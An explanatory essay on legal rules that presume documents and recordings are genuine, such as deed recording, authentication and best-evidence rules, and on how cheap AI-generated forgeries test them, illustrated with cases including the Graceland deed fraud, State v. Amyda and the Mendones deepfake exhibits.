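# Legal and institutional rules that presume a genuine original

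## What a rule assumes when it accepts an original

Courts, land registries, banks, auditors and regulators settle many questions by looking at artifacts, such as deeds, signed contracts, photographs, recordings and logs, that someone offers as traces of an event. Most of the rules on when to accept an artifact date from a time when a convincing forgery took skill, equipment and a willingness to risk prison. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video on request, has made skill and equipment matter much less. This change badly weakens some rules and hardly affects others. The recording of land deeds shows the difference fairly clearly because the rule is simple.

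A landowner in Tennessee transfers a house by signing a deed in front of a notary, a state-commissioned officer who confirms the signer's identity. Someone then takes the deed to the county register of deeds, who keeps the public record of land ownership. As the law stood in January 2026, the register's office did not have to ask for identification. The register checked the deed's form and the notary's certificate and, if both were in order, had to record the deed. TACIR's *Protecting Tennesseans from Real Estate Fraud* (2026), a study by the state's Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, quotes the state attorney general's opinion that, unless a statute makes an exception, the register "must file the deed".

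A Missouri woman, Lisa Jeanine Findley, exploited this arrangement to target Graceland, Elvis Presley's former home in Memphis. She forged the signatures of Presley's late daughter and a Florida notary on a $3.8 million promissory note and a deed of trust, which pledges land as security for a loan. She filed the deed of trust with the Memphis register, according to *Tennessee Deed Fraud Law Update*, and a newspaper carried notice of a foreclosure auction for 23 May 2024. Both the loan and the lender were fictitious. Presley's granddaughter sued, and a judge stopped the sale. The notary indicated that she had never met the supposed signer, the Salina Post (2025) reported. A phone call to her would have exposed the scheme, but no rule required one. Findley relied on a fake company, forged documents and false court filings, and as far as the public account shows, she did not need AI (U.S. Department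 of Justice, *Woman Pleads Guilty to Scheme to Defraud Elvis Presley's Family*, 2025).

A forged deed does not make the forger the owner. St. Clair County, Illinois, tells residents that recording a document does not by itself transfer a property and that a fraudulent deed does not override the lawful owner's rights. But the false entry can mislead a buyer or lender, and the owner has to spend money to get rid of it.

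### Authenticity, integrity, accuracy and truth

An artifact is authentic if it is what the person offering it says it is. Integrity requires only that the artifact has not changed since a given moment. The Graceland paper was a forgery, but it had integrity once it was in the register's books. A public register is very good at keeping documents unchanged, including forged ones. In North Carolina, Guilford County's *Deed Fraud Information and Resources* warns victims that the register has no authority to remove a fraudulent document from the system.

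Accuracy, meaning whether the process that made the record captured what happened, is a further question. In *State v. Crawley*, a 2011 North Carolina case included in UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts*, a phone company employee and a detective identified a set of call records. Their testimony was enough to show that the records came from Sprint/Nextel, as the state claimed, but the jury had to decide whether they were accurate.

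An authentic, intact artifact can still contain a lie. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notary Sentenced to 57 Months' Imprisonment for Real Estate Fraud Scheme* (2026) describes Shaneika Seymore of Memphis, who notarised fraudulent deeds as part of a scheme that involved more than 30 properties. She had become a notary through a genuine application in which she stated that she had no felony conviction, although she had one for theft.

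Authenticity also depends on how much the party offering the item (the proponent) claims about it. A printout offered as "a message that came from this number" is easier to authenticate than the same printout offered as "a message the defendant typed". Johnson (2025) argues that the American federal rule requires proponents to support only what they affirmatively claim, whereas on the conventional view they must also support whatever facts make the item relevant. If Johnson is right, a cautious proponent can meet the requirement by claiming very little.

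Several tools help people keep track of an artifact, and each covers less than it may seem to.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. An investigator who copies a phone can compute the hash of the copy that day, and anyone can compute it again before trial. If the codes match, nobody has altered the copy in between, but someone may have faked a photograph on the phone before it was copied.

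A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, which shows that whoever held the key signed a given hash. If a bank signs a statement showing a balance of $900 and the customer changes it to $9,000, the signature no longer matches the file, and software will flag the mismatch. A matching signature does not show who had the key when the statement was signed, or whether the bank's original figure was right.

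Metadata is data stored with a file about how it was made, such as the device, time and software. A photograph's metadata may give the time as 14:05 on 3 March, but that is only what the phone's clock showed, and ordinary software can change it. Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. If an officer seals a phone in a bag on Monday and a technician signs for it on Tuesday, but nobody can account for Wednesday, the other side can question the gap. The record does not cover what the owner did to the phone on Sunday, before the officer sealed it. C2PA, an open standard for signed records of how a file was made and edited, combines hashes, signatures and metadata.

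### Four forms of the assumption

Rules take the genuineness of artifacts for granted in four main ways, and the most familiar is a low standard for admission. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the proponent needs only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims. Under this sufficiency standard, the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the item genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises a voice on a recording can be enough. The standard can be this low because the jury still has to weigh the item, and because few forgeries used to reach a jury.

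Elsewhere the law presumes that a document is genuine until someone objects. Under rule 32.19 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998), a party to an English civil case admits the authenticity of a document it receives from the other side unless it serves a notice requiring proof. The notice is due by the deadline for witness statements or within seven days of receiving the document, whichever is later. Burrows describes a bank that wanted proof of the date on a divorce agreement but served its notice two weeks late. On the sixth day of trial, it was asking the court to excuse the delay.

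The presumption for cheques and promissory notes in American commercial law is harder to rebut. *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-308*, one state's version of a widely adopted model code, treats a signature as admitted unless the other side specifically denies it in its pleadings, the formal statement of its case. Even after a denial, it presumes the signature authentic, except in a claim against a supposed signer who has died or become incompetent by the time of trial. That exception would fit the Graceland note, whose supposed signer died in January 2023. Tennessee's recording rule had no such safeguard, and both supposed signers of one deed Seymore notarised had died before the date of signing.

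A certificate can also take the place of a witness. Federal Rule 902 lists items that need no outside proof of authenticity, including documents with a notary's certificate, certified copies of public records, and business records with a custodian's written certification. Since December 2017 the list has included output from computer systems and data copied from devices. Law Journal Newsletters (2018) gives the example of a company that wants to use a report from the Windows registry, a database inside the operating system, to show what someone did on a computer. The company once had to bring an expert to court, but now the expert can sign a statement explaining how Windows creates the registry, provided that the other side gets notice.

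Accepting a certified copy saves money, and it works as long as the certificate covers the step in doubt, which it may not. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, an article the nonprofit wrote with the National Center for State Courts, reports a scenario from Judge Erica Yew of California. Someone brings a false vehicle title to a county clerk, who lacks the expertise to spot it and enters it in the official records. The person then asks for a certified copy and takes it to court. The copy is accurate and the certificate is honest, but neither shows where the clerk's document came from.

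Some rules require people to keep or produce "the original". Federal Rule of Evidence 1002, for example, requires an original to prove what a writing, recording or photograph contains. This makes sense for paper documents, because the first copy carries ink and pen pressure that a photocopy loses. Data has no such first copy, so the rules treat any printout that accurately reflects the information as an original. Rule 1003 admits a duplicate on the same terms unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity. *New Laws Affect Filing of E-Documents*, from the Nashville Register of Deeds, explains that Tennessee's rules for filing deeds electronically require a certificate from a lawyer or from the custodian of the "original version of the electronic document". A fabricated file also has an original version and a custodian, so identifying them doesn't show that its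 contents are genuine.

### What forgery used to cost

These rules were reasonable when forgery was difficult. Forging a deed required suitable paper, skilled penmanship and a seal. Doctoring a photograph required a darkroom and hours of retouching, and faking a long recording of a particular person's voice required a gifted mimic. Anyone who did the work or paid for it also risked prison.

People forged documents anyway. The Donation of Constantine, in which a Roman emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over the western empire, was a medieval fabrication. The scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed it in 1440, partly by pointing to Latin that nobody wrote in Constantine's time. Courts still catch forgers through anachronisms. *Fraudulent documents* (Robson, 2020) describes an English case over emails, one of which was dated 18 December 2006 but mentioned Cyclone Gonu, a storm of June 2007.

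The weakness in land records is not new. In *Ramsey v. Riley*, decided by the Ohio Supreme Court in 1844, a county recorder had entered a forged receipt for a mortgage debt. A buyer relied on the receipt, bought the land and lost it when the mortgaged property was sold. The court held that the recorder was not liable because he had acted without malice or corruption. The Ohio Attorney General later concluded that a recorder could be personally liable on an official bond for refusing a document that the law entitled to be recorded. According to TACIR, Ohio has since given recorders some discretion to refuse suspicious documents.

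Fraud has become cheaper to commit. "There has always been property fraud," the president of the Tennessee Registers Association says in AARP's *Fighting Back Against Tennessee Real Estate Fraud*, but electronic tools make it easier. According to CivAI, making a convincing fake video takes only an inexpensive monthly subscription and a few moments' work. The penalties have not fallen. Seymore got 57 months and Findley nearly five years. But a penalty deters only people who expect investigators to find them, and TACIR notes that where nobody asks for identification at the counter, it can be very hard to learn who filed a false deed.

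United States federal courts used to admit statements in any authenticated document at least 20 years old, despite the general bar on hearsay (statements made out of court), on the theory that age was a sign of reliability. A 2017 amendment limited this exception to documents from before 1998. Lampley's *Something Old and Something New* attributes the change to the internet, where a document's age is no longer much evidence that it can be trusted. Rule 901, however, still lets a party authenticate a document or data compilation, including computer files from as recently as 2006, by showing that it is at least 20 years old, looks unsuspicious and was somewhere a genuine one would likely be.

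### How much a recording proves when fakes are cheap

An example with invented numbers shows how much the price of forgery matters. Suppose that in a large set of disputes, one person accuses another of making a threat by phone, and half of the accusations are true, so the prior odds are even. When the accusation is true, a genuine recording exists in 40% of cases. When it is false, a forged recording turns up in 0.1% of cases if forgery is expensive and in 5% if it is cheap.

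The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a recording if the accusation is true, divided by the chance of seeing one if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the recording appears.

| Invented scenario | Recordings per 1,000 true accusations | Recordings per 1,000 false accusations | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the accusation is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
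| Forging is dear | 400 | 1 | 400 | 99.8% |
| Forging is cheap | 400 | 50 | 8 | 89% |
| Forging is cheap, and the recording must also match the phone company's log | 380 | 1 | 380 | 99.7% |

When forging is easy, the chance that a recording supports a false accusation rises from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 9, even though the genuine recordings haven't changed. Confidence falls further when accusations are less likely to be true in the first place. If only one in five is true, a recording that used to give 99% confidence now gives 67%. Under a sufficiency standard, the judge would still admit the recording in all of these scenarios, because a reasonable juror could accept it.

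The last row assumes that 95% of genuine recordings match the log but only 2% of forgeries do. This check alone nearly restores the ratio, but only if faking the recording doesn't make it easier to fake the log.

The example leaves out people who forge evidence for a true claim. It also leaves out the liar's dividend, the benefit a dishonest person gets when the public knows about fakes and so doubts genuine recordings. The 5% is a guess at a quantity nobody has measured well.

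### The test

The arithmetic suggests three questions about any rule: whether it accepts the artifact alone, whether a forger must also corrupt a source they do not control, and who must notice the fake and pay to challenge it.

A rule withstands forgery if the forger must also corrupt an independent source. It weakens if the artifact alone is enough but someone with the means and a reason to check it has a fair chance to object. It fails if the artifact alone is enough and the person who would have to object is unlikely to find out in time or cannot afford to contest it.

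Tennessee's recording rule, as of January 2026, fails because it does not require the register to check with an independent source. The notary could have been that source, but the register looked only at the notary's certificate, which is part of the paper and which Findley had forged. A duty to contact the notary would have stopped Findley. It would not have stopped Seymore, who was a real notary, but a forger who uses a real notary has to recruit an accomplice who signs in their own name and can go to prison.

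It is up to the owner to notice a fraudulent deed. Presley's family had a newspaper notice and lawyers. In most Tennessee counties, other owners can sign up for an email alert, and the register in Hamilton County sends a notice when someone files a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever interest the signer has without guaranteeing any. People who do not sign up may hear nothing. *SB1270-HB2396 Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Dougherty, 2025) found that fraudsters in Virginia mainly target vacant property with no mortgage, where no resident would see a stranger looking round and no lender would ask questions.

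Illinois does somewhat better. Since January 2026, it has required every county to have a process for referring suspicious deeds to an administrative law judge, which takes some of the cost off the owner. But the recorder must first suspect the deed, and a well-made forgery gives little cause for suspicion, so the rule is less effective against one. A 2026 Tennessee bill would require a sworn statement from whoever prepared the deed, though that statement could be forged too. A lawyer or title agent would also have to give a licence number, which would be more useful if the register checked it against the licensing body's list.

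Challenging evidence can be a heavy burden even when the doubt is justified. CivAI reports that a Florida woman spent two days in jail over text messages that her former boyfriend allegedly fabricated with AI. Prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges.

The English presumption is weaker but still works, because the person who must object is already in the lawsuit, has the document and usually has a lawyer. Someone whose signature is on the page knows at once whether to serve the notice. The bank that missed its deadline had the same amount of time but was in a worse position, because a bank's files are unlikely to show when a defendant signed a divorce agreement.

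## Getting a recording or document admitted in court

Unlike the English presumption, the main American rule requires anyone who wants to use a recording or document at trial to first give the judge some reason to believe it is genuine, and the jury does not see it until then. The reason can be slight, and often it is only that a witness looked at the item and recognised what was in it.

### Judge and jury

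Suppose a landlord sues a former tenant for damage and has a phone video of the tenant kicking in a door. Under Federal Rule 901(a), which many states have copied, the landlord must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the video is what he claims. Rule 104 determines whether the judge or the jury makes that finding.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone decides most questions about admissibility, such as whether a witness is qualified as an expert. The judge uses the preponderance standard, meaning more likely than not. Rule 104(b) covers evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. The landlord's video is irrelevant unless it shows the tenant at that door, so authenticity falls under 104(b). There the judge applies only the sufficiency standard, and the jury decides whether the video is genuine.

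In *Huddleston v. United States*, a 1988 case about stolen videotapes, the Supreme Court held that a judge applying Rule 104(b) considers all the evidence but does not weigh the witnesses' credibility. If the landlord's brother swears that he filmed the kick and the judge privately thinks he is lying, the video should still go to the jury. State judges apply much the same test. The Iowa Court of Appeals wrote in *State of Iowa v. Tacoa Talley* (2024) that the foundational bar "is low". A draft Rule 901(c) would give federal judges more to decide when a party has evidence of AI fabrication.

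It makes sense to leave the question of forgery to jurors because it is sometimes the whole dispute, and a judge who settled it when ruling on admission would be deciding the case. This reason is weaker in a bail hearing or a family court, where no jury sits. One judge decides both whether to admit the item and whether it is genuine, sometimes with no lawyer on one side to point out problems with it.

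Rule 104(b) also lets a judge admit an item first and hear the supporting proof later. Iowa's Supreme Court considered such a case, *State v. Manning*, in October 2025. A convenience store's camera had filmed a fight in the parking lot. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the prosecution explained that the store had sent a detective the wrong time stamps and that he noticed too late to get the right footage. Only an officer's body-camera recording of the store's video was left. Laird (2025) explains in *A video of a video could be used as evidence* that the jury could see this recording because it had a proper foundation. According to Casemine's *Retroactive Authentication of Bodycam-Captured Surveillance Video*, part of that foundation came from a witness who testified after the judge had admitted the video. The officer had recorded it from the store's own system, so a forger would have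 had to get into that system first.

### Three ways to authenticate an item

Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of sufficient evidence and does not limit proponents to them. Proponents of recordings and messages lean mostly on three.

The simplest way to authenticate a recording, under Rule 901(b)(1), is through a witness with knowledge. A neighbour who stood in the hallway can testify that the landlord's video fairly shows what she saw, even if she didn't film it and doesn't know how the phone works. This protects well against easily made forgeries, because the forger also needs someone who will lie under oath and face cross-examination. It protects less well against small edits, because a neighbour who did witness a shouting match may honestly vouch for a recording in which someone has changed one sentence.

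Under Rule 901(b)(4), a proponent can support an item's authenticity by pointing to its distinctive characteristics, "taken together with all the circumstances". A text message may use a nickname that only a few people know, or mention a dentist's appointment that really took place. Before generative AI, few outsiders could have got such details right. Now someone with a few months of a person's real messages can have software write more in the same style, using the same nicknames. The circumstances are harder to fake than the contents. If the message proposed meeting behind a pharmacy at four o'clock, and the pharmacy's camera shows the supposed sender waiting there at that time, a forger would have had to arrange that as well.

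Under Rule 901(b)(5), a witness may identify a speaker after hearing the person's voice at any time, in circumstances that connect the voice with the speaker. A detective who interviewed a suspect for twenty minutes after the arrest can therefore identify the same voice on a recording made months earlier. The rule for handwriting is stricter, because a lay witness cannot identify it from familiarity acquired for the lawsuit. Voice cloning software copies the qualities by which listeners recognise a voice, so voice identification does little to rule out a clone, though it can rule out a different speaker.

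In *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* (Grasz, 2026), a divided federal appeals panel upheld the South Dakota convictions of two defendants, who are serving 22 and 27 years. A car had run a man over, and the jury watched a compilation of footage from a home security camera. The defendants argued that one of the man's siblings had been driving and that an aunt had deleted footage to protect her. HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* reports that the majority found the government had met the "low bar" of Rule 901(b)(4), which allows evidence to be authenticated by its characteristics and circumstances, because the circumstances as a whole confirmed that the footage was authentic.

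In July 2026, the full Eighth Circuit refused to rehear *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, over a dissent. According to the dissent, the jury never heard what type of camera made the recording, what software was used to download the footage, how either of them worked, or why parts were missing. Some gaps lasted a few seconds and one lasted more than 22 minutes. No part of the recording showed the car hitting the man or who was driving. Police got the footage from a relative of a potential suspect instead of taking it from the server themselves.

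The dissent relied on a 1974 decision, *United States v. McMillan*, under which proponents of audio recordings were to show that the operator was competent, that nobody had changed or deleted anything, and how the recording had been preserved. The dissent argued that judges should now be "more stringent in considering foundation". AI matters little here, since 22 minutes of footage can be deleted without a video generator, and requiring police to fetch the footage from the server would have dealt with both deletion and fabrication.

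### Originals and duplicates

Once a proponent has authenticated an item, the opponent may still object that it is only a copy. The best evidence rule, Federal Rule 1002, requires an original only when a party is proving the item's contents. A neighbour who saw the tenant kick the door can therefore describe the kick without producing any video, but one who only watched the video generally cannot, because she would be describing the video's contents.

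The rule requiring an original developed when clerks copied documents by hand and made mistakes. Rule 1001 therefore defines a duplicate by how it was made. A photocopy or electronic copy that accurately reproduces the original qualifies, but a transcript typed by a listener does not. Rule 1003 allows a duplicate in place of the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair.

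Any accurate output of stored data counts as an original, so the landlord's video may have several. If his brother filmed it and sent it to him through a messaging app, the app probably compressed the file and removed much of its metadata. The landlord's version is still a duplicate because it shows the same door and the same kick. It is good enough for jurors who only need to see the picture, but an examiner looking for signs of editing may need data that the app removed.

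The rule requires only that the copy match its source, so a perfect copy of a fabricated clip satisfies it. Even an opponent who gets a duplicate excluded may gain little, because Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the contents when the original is lost or cannot be obtained, unless the proponent lost or destroyed it in bad faith.

### *State v. Amyda*

The Iowa Supreme Court applied Iowa's rules 5.901 and 5.1003, which correspond to Federal Rules 901 and 1003, on 9 October 2026 in a case where nobody had the original. The facts come from Brown (2026), *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*.

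A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and she identified him as Max Amyda. Police could not find the device that recorded the video or trace the file's history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse, and before trial he asked the judge to exclude the video.

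Amyda first argued that, to authenticate the video, the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. Only whoever filmed it and anyone else awake in the room could have done that. He also invoked the best evidence rule. The video was a copy, and he said there was a genuine question about its authenticity because AI can now produce convincing fabrications. The trial judge rejected both arguments, and a jury convicted Amyda. The Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court affirmed. Justice Mansfield wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court, according to LexBlog's *Nyemaster Goode*, an index of one Iowa law firm's posts.

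On authentication, the court held that circumstantial evidence is enough, without an eyewitness or camera operator, and that the woman's detailed testimony about the room, her body, her clothing and the hand could support a finding that the video showed what the prosecution said it did. On the best evidence rule, it held that Amyda had not raised a genuine question, because his lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The justices acknowledged that convincing fabrications are a growing risk, but did not consider speculation about them enough.

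A contrary ruling that required an eyewitness would have protected offenders who choose sleeping or unconscious victims, because those victims cannot testify about what happened. If any defendant could exclude a recording by mentioning that deepfakes exist, hardly any recording without an eyewitness would reach a jury.

### What a forger with photographs could copy

The court's reasoning on authentication depends on the four details the woman recognised. Each is something a camera could have captured on another day.

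| Detail she identified | What a forger would need | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | A few photographs of the room | Visitors, housemates, anyone who saw pictures online |
| Clothing | A photograph of her wearing it | Friends and followers |
| Her body | Photographs showing the features she recognised | Many people if the features are usually visible, very few if clothes cover them |
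| Tattoo on his hand | A clear photograph of the hand | Almost anyone who knows him |

Someone with all four sets of photographs could in principle use software to combine them into one scene. Pictures of her body would be the hardest to get, which would narrow the suspects a good deal, perhaps to former partners.

As an invented example, suppose that all four details match in 95 of every 100 genuine videos of this event, in 1 of every 10,000 videos of other people in other rooms, and in 90 of every 100 forgeries built from photographs of these two people. The match is then 9,500 times as likely if the video is genuine as if it shows strangers, which all but rules out a mistake about who and where. But it is only about 1.06 times as likely if the video is genuine as if it is a tailored forgery, so it is almost no evidence against forgery. Before such software existed, a forger would have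 needed lookalikes and a copy of the room, so a tailored forgery was hardly worth considering.

The woman could confirm everything in the video except the event itself, because she was asleep. The verdict could still be right. A forger would have needed a motive, the photographs and a willingness to fabricate a video of a sexual assault, and there was no evidence that such a person existed. Brown describes the conviction as based "in part" on the video, and the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. But forgery is unlikely here because of the circumstances around the video, while the four matching details on which the court's holding relies do little to rule it out.

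A detail that no photograph contains, and that the police can check elsewhere, would have been stronger evidence. Examples are a phone company's record that put Amyda's phone at the house that night, a provider's record of which account sent the video, or a lamp in the picture that she had bought the day before and never photographed. In a North Carolina case, *State v. Leggett*, decided in January 2026, the victim also recognised herself, the room and the man's hands in recordings made while she was unconscious. But she had found the recordings in her husband's own email account, according to UNC School of Government's *Case summaries* (2026). A forger would have had to plant them there as well as make them, and an examiner could check for that. This is not conclusive, because a wife may be able to get into her husband's account.

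Authentication by recognisable features looks weaker when tested against forgery. The witness compares the video with a room and a hand that a forger could have photographed, so the video is almost its own proof of authenticity. A criminal defendant does get a fair chance to object, because they know about the video before trial and have a lawyer.

The defendant had difficulty finding something to say because the court wanted evidence about this particular video, and with no device or file history, the defence had only the copy the woman received. Testing that copy with detection software may not settle whether it is genuine. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a professor who built tools for spotting deepfakes, now finds that deepfakes get past them. The missing device hurt the defendant more than the prosecution.

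### A stricter answer in New York

Eight months earlier, New York's highest court had found a similar foundation insufficient. *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)* (Wilson, 2026) began when the authorities accused a mother of failing to protect her daughter from sexual abuse by a live-in boyfriend. The evidence was three video clips. Weber (2026) reports in *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence in the Age* that FBI agents found the clips on the computer of an unrelated man they were investigating for child pornography. He told them that he had hacked into home security cameras.

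The mother confirmed that the people in still images were her daughter and her former boyfriend. Investigators testified that the living room matched. The daughter denied any sexual contact, and neither she nor her mother testified. Family Court admitted the clips and found abuse, and an appeals court agreed that doubts about the clips affected their weight as evidence, not their admissibility.

The Court of Appeals reversed, by four votes to three, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*. It applied *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 case that calls for testimony from a witness to the events, someone who ran or maintained the camera, or someone else who can say that the video accurately shows what was in front of the lens. Nobody had given such testimony. The man who stole the clips had cut them from longer footage, no witness said they were unaltered,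 and about two and a half years had passed between the theft and the FBI's discovery. Much of the FBI agent's account was hearsay.

Chief Judge Wilson wrote that what matters most is whether the events are real, rather than whether some features of the video match real life. The Iowa court did not draw this distinction. He also called the likelihood of alteration "beside the point", because the proponent has to lay the foundation whether or not anyone has shown tampering.

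In one dissent, Judge Troutman pointed out that nobody had raised deepfakes in Family Court and warned that "abusers will escape accountability". In the other, Judge Singas argued that the technology needed to fake such clips was not available when the camera recorded them, around 2019, or when the FBI recovered them, around 2022. Her argument seems the stronger one, at least for 2019, because faking a scene of two particular people in their own living room took far more skill then. If a third party can show that a file existed in 2019, no tool released later could have made it.

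The New York decision need not be as damaging as the dissenters feared, because better evidence was probably available. Investigators had the boyfriend's computers but offered no evidence from them. An examiner might have found the camera's software or traces of the longer footage, which would have tied the clips to a source that neither the hacker nor the FBI controlled. Iowa's police looked for the device but couldn't find it. A sensible rule would treat those situations differently by expecting proponents to produce independent support when they can get it. Neither court's formula quite does that.

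### When silence admits a document

In civil cases, the proponent often doesn't have to show that a document is authentic, because nobody objects. Under England's rule 32.19, a party who receives a document through disclosure, the stage at which the parties show each other the documents that bear on the case, admits that it is authentic unless they object. The admission covers only authenticity, so a tenant who accepts that an invoice came from a builder on the date it bears can still argue that the builder never did the work.

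Objecting is easy in principle, because the notice requiring proof is a short court form, N268, and the recipient does not have to give reasons. The rule does not apply to small claims, which in England are usually disputes of up to £10,000. The people most at risk are those with somewhat larger cases and no solicitor. They may never have heard of the notice, and they need a good explanation if they ask for more time after the deadline.

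Under Rule 193.7 of the Texas civil procedure rules, a party that hands over a document in answer to a written request authenticates it for use against itself, unless it objects. It has ten days to object after it actually learns that the other side will use the document. The objection must give a specific basis and have a good-faith basis in fact and law. For example, if a contractor hands over an email promising to finish by June and does not object in time, the homeowner who requested it does not need a witness to prove that the email is genuine.

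The Texas rule resists forgery fairly well because the document comes from the files of the party it is used against. A homeowner who wanted to use a fake would first have to get it into the contractor's files. This could be done by email, since a company that must produce everything in a mailbox will produce spoofed messages too. A large company has staff who would notice a fake, but a plumber working alone may hand over four thousand messages without reading them. The rule then treats a message as authentic unless the plumber objects within ten days of learning that the other side means to use it.

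The requirement to give a specific basis also burdens the objecting party in a way that the English notice does not. A person may be sure that she never wrote a message but not know how it got there. Swearing that she did not write it may be enough to object, but she may need a forensic examiner to persuade a jury.

Suppose a claim is worth $12,000 and an examination costs $5,000. The defendant is 80% sure that the key document is fake, and the examiner has an even chance of proving it if it is. The examination then has a 40% chance of saving her $12,000, which is worth $4,800 on average, a little less than the fee. A sensible person who is probably right would not pay for it. (The numbers are invented, and a court may make the loser repay the fee, but she has to find the $5,000 first.)

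In American federal courts, refusing to admit that a document is genuine can also cost money. Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party ask another for this admission, and silence for 30 days counts as giving it. If the recipient refuses and the sender later proves the document genuine, Rule 37(c)(2) lets the sender recover the expense of proving it, including lawyers' fees, unless the recipient had reasonable grounds for expecting to win the point. This penalty discourages people from denying documents they know to be real. It also worries poor litigants with honest doubts, because they cannot tell in advance whether a judge will find their grounds reasonable.

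Rules like these save a lot of money, since most documents in most lawsuits are genuine and nobody wants to pay a witness to confirm it. They still work about as well as they ever did between two companies with lawyers. When one side has no lawyer, they fail the same test as Tennessee's recording rule, because a document is admitted without a witness to vouch for it and the person who would have to object doesn't know there is a deadline. A plain warning on the first page of the bundle, with the deadline and the objection form attached, would remove part of the problem at almost no cost.

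### Who has to check in France

Under article 1373 of the French Civil Code, a party can disown handwriting or a signature that the other side attributes to them, and an heir can decline to recognise a dead relative's handwriting or signature. Article 287 of the Code of Civil Procedure then requires the judge to verify the document, unless the case can be decided without it. The judge can order the parties to produce other papers for comparison, have the person write a passage from dictation, or appoint an expert. A person who denies a signature does not have to prove that it is not theirs, but a judge who concludes that they did sign can fine them up to €10,000.

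France also treats copies more cautiously than Rule 1003 does. A reliable copy has the same weight as evidence as the original, but if the original still exists, a party can always demand to see it.

Documents drawn up by a French notary get much stronger protection. The notary is a legally trained public official who usually drafts the deed as well as witnessing the signature. The deed is conclusive proof of what the notary personally did and observed, and anyone disputing that has to bring a formal claim of forgery. This makes a forged notarial deed harder to challenge than an ordinary contract, but the notary keeps the original, so a forger would have to tamper with the notary's own files.

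For signatures, the French arrangement greatly reduces the cost problem, because a party can deny a signature almost for free and prompt an inquiry by a judge who can demand samples. The judge still decides which party advances an expert's fee. The duty to verify applies only to writings. When a party disputes a video or voice recording, the judge may choose whether to order an examination, and weighs the recording along with the other evidence.

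## Challenging an item as fabricated, and answering the challenge

In France, when a party disowns a signature, the judge inquires into it. American, English and Canadian courts mostly wait for someone to object, and often expect that person to give a reason. A fake may then pass because nobody objects, or someone may cast doubt on a genuine recording because objecting takes little effort and might work. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* presents these as two sides of the same problem. Making it easier to object reduces the first risk but increases the second.

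### Fake witness videos in California

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued Cushman & Wakefield, a property services company, in Alameda County, California, without a lawyer. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial, and submitted videos, photographs and screenshots as evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of the exhibits had been altered or made with generative AI, according to eDiscovery Today, a legal blog that quotes her order at length.

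Two of the videos supposedly showed a woman named Geri Haas giving her account. Kolakowski compared them with a third video of Haas that looked like a recording of a real conversation. The speaker in the suspect videos had only a "passing resemblance" to Haas, with a different accent, rhythm and gestures. She spoke in a monotone and didn't pause where a person would. Her mouth did not match the words, and the video looped. In a photograph that supposedly came from a doorbell camera, a man appeared in colour against a black and white background.

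The monotone is weak evidence, because a nervous person reading from a script may also speak that way. The comparison with the third video is stronger, provided that video was genuine, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a man to appear in colour on a grey porch. The most useful sign came from outside the files. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, Maridol Mendones mentioned at an earlier hearing that some of the witnesses shown in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. A living witness could have settled the question for their own video by appearing briefly.

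In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits, and she later issued a tentative ruling against them. They contested it but did not attend the hearing on 9 September 2025, so she made it final. As a terminating sanction, she dismissed the case "with prejudice", as DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025) notes, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claim again. She decided not to refer them for prosecution because she thought that would be both too severe and not remedial enough.

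Kolakowski wanted the sanction to deter others. It should deter a plaintiff who is tempted to strengthen a good claim with fake evidence, but it does less to deter someone whose claim is worthless without the fake, because that person loses only the filing fee and some time.

The judge doubted other exhibits too, but wrote that she did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to establish whether they were authentic, so she ruled only on those she could judge by eye. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* reproduces a warning about the case from Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, who thinks these fakes were crude and many people would struggle to spot better ones. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator interviewed in Mach's (2026) *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, similarly notes that the court itself questioned the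 evidence because of visible oddities that a better fake would not have.

Cushman & Wakefield had lawyers and an obvious reason to check the videos, so easy forgery weakens the summary judgment procedure but does not make it fail. The result would have been much less certain if both sides had represented themselves and the videos had been better.

### Whether the phone's metadata proved anything

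Maridol Mendones tried to blame Haas for one of the videos. Judge Kolakowski responded by citing the file's metadata, which listed the recording device as an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, arrived only with iOS 18 and needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. The judge saw this as a problem for the plaintiff's account.

The argument is weak. It holds only if a phone must have its own AI features before someone can use it to pass off an AI video. But a person can generate the video on a website, using any computer, and film the screen with an old phone, or copy metadata from a genuine iPhone clip onto the generated one. Apple Intelligence, in any case, was not a tool for making a chosen person appear to give testimony. The judge was careful to say that she was "assuming the veracity of the metadata", a large assumption about a file she had already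 found to be fake.

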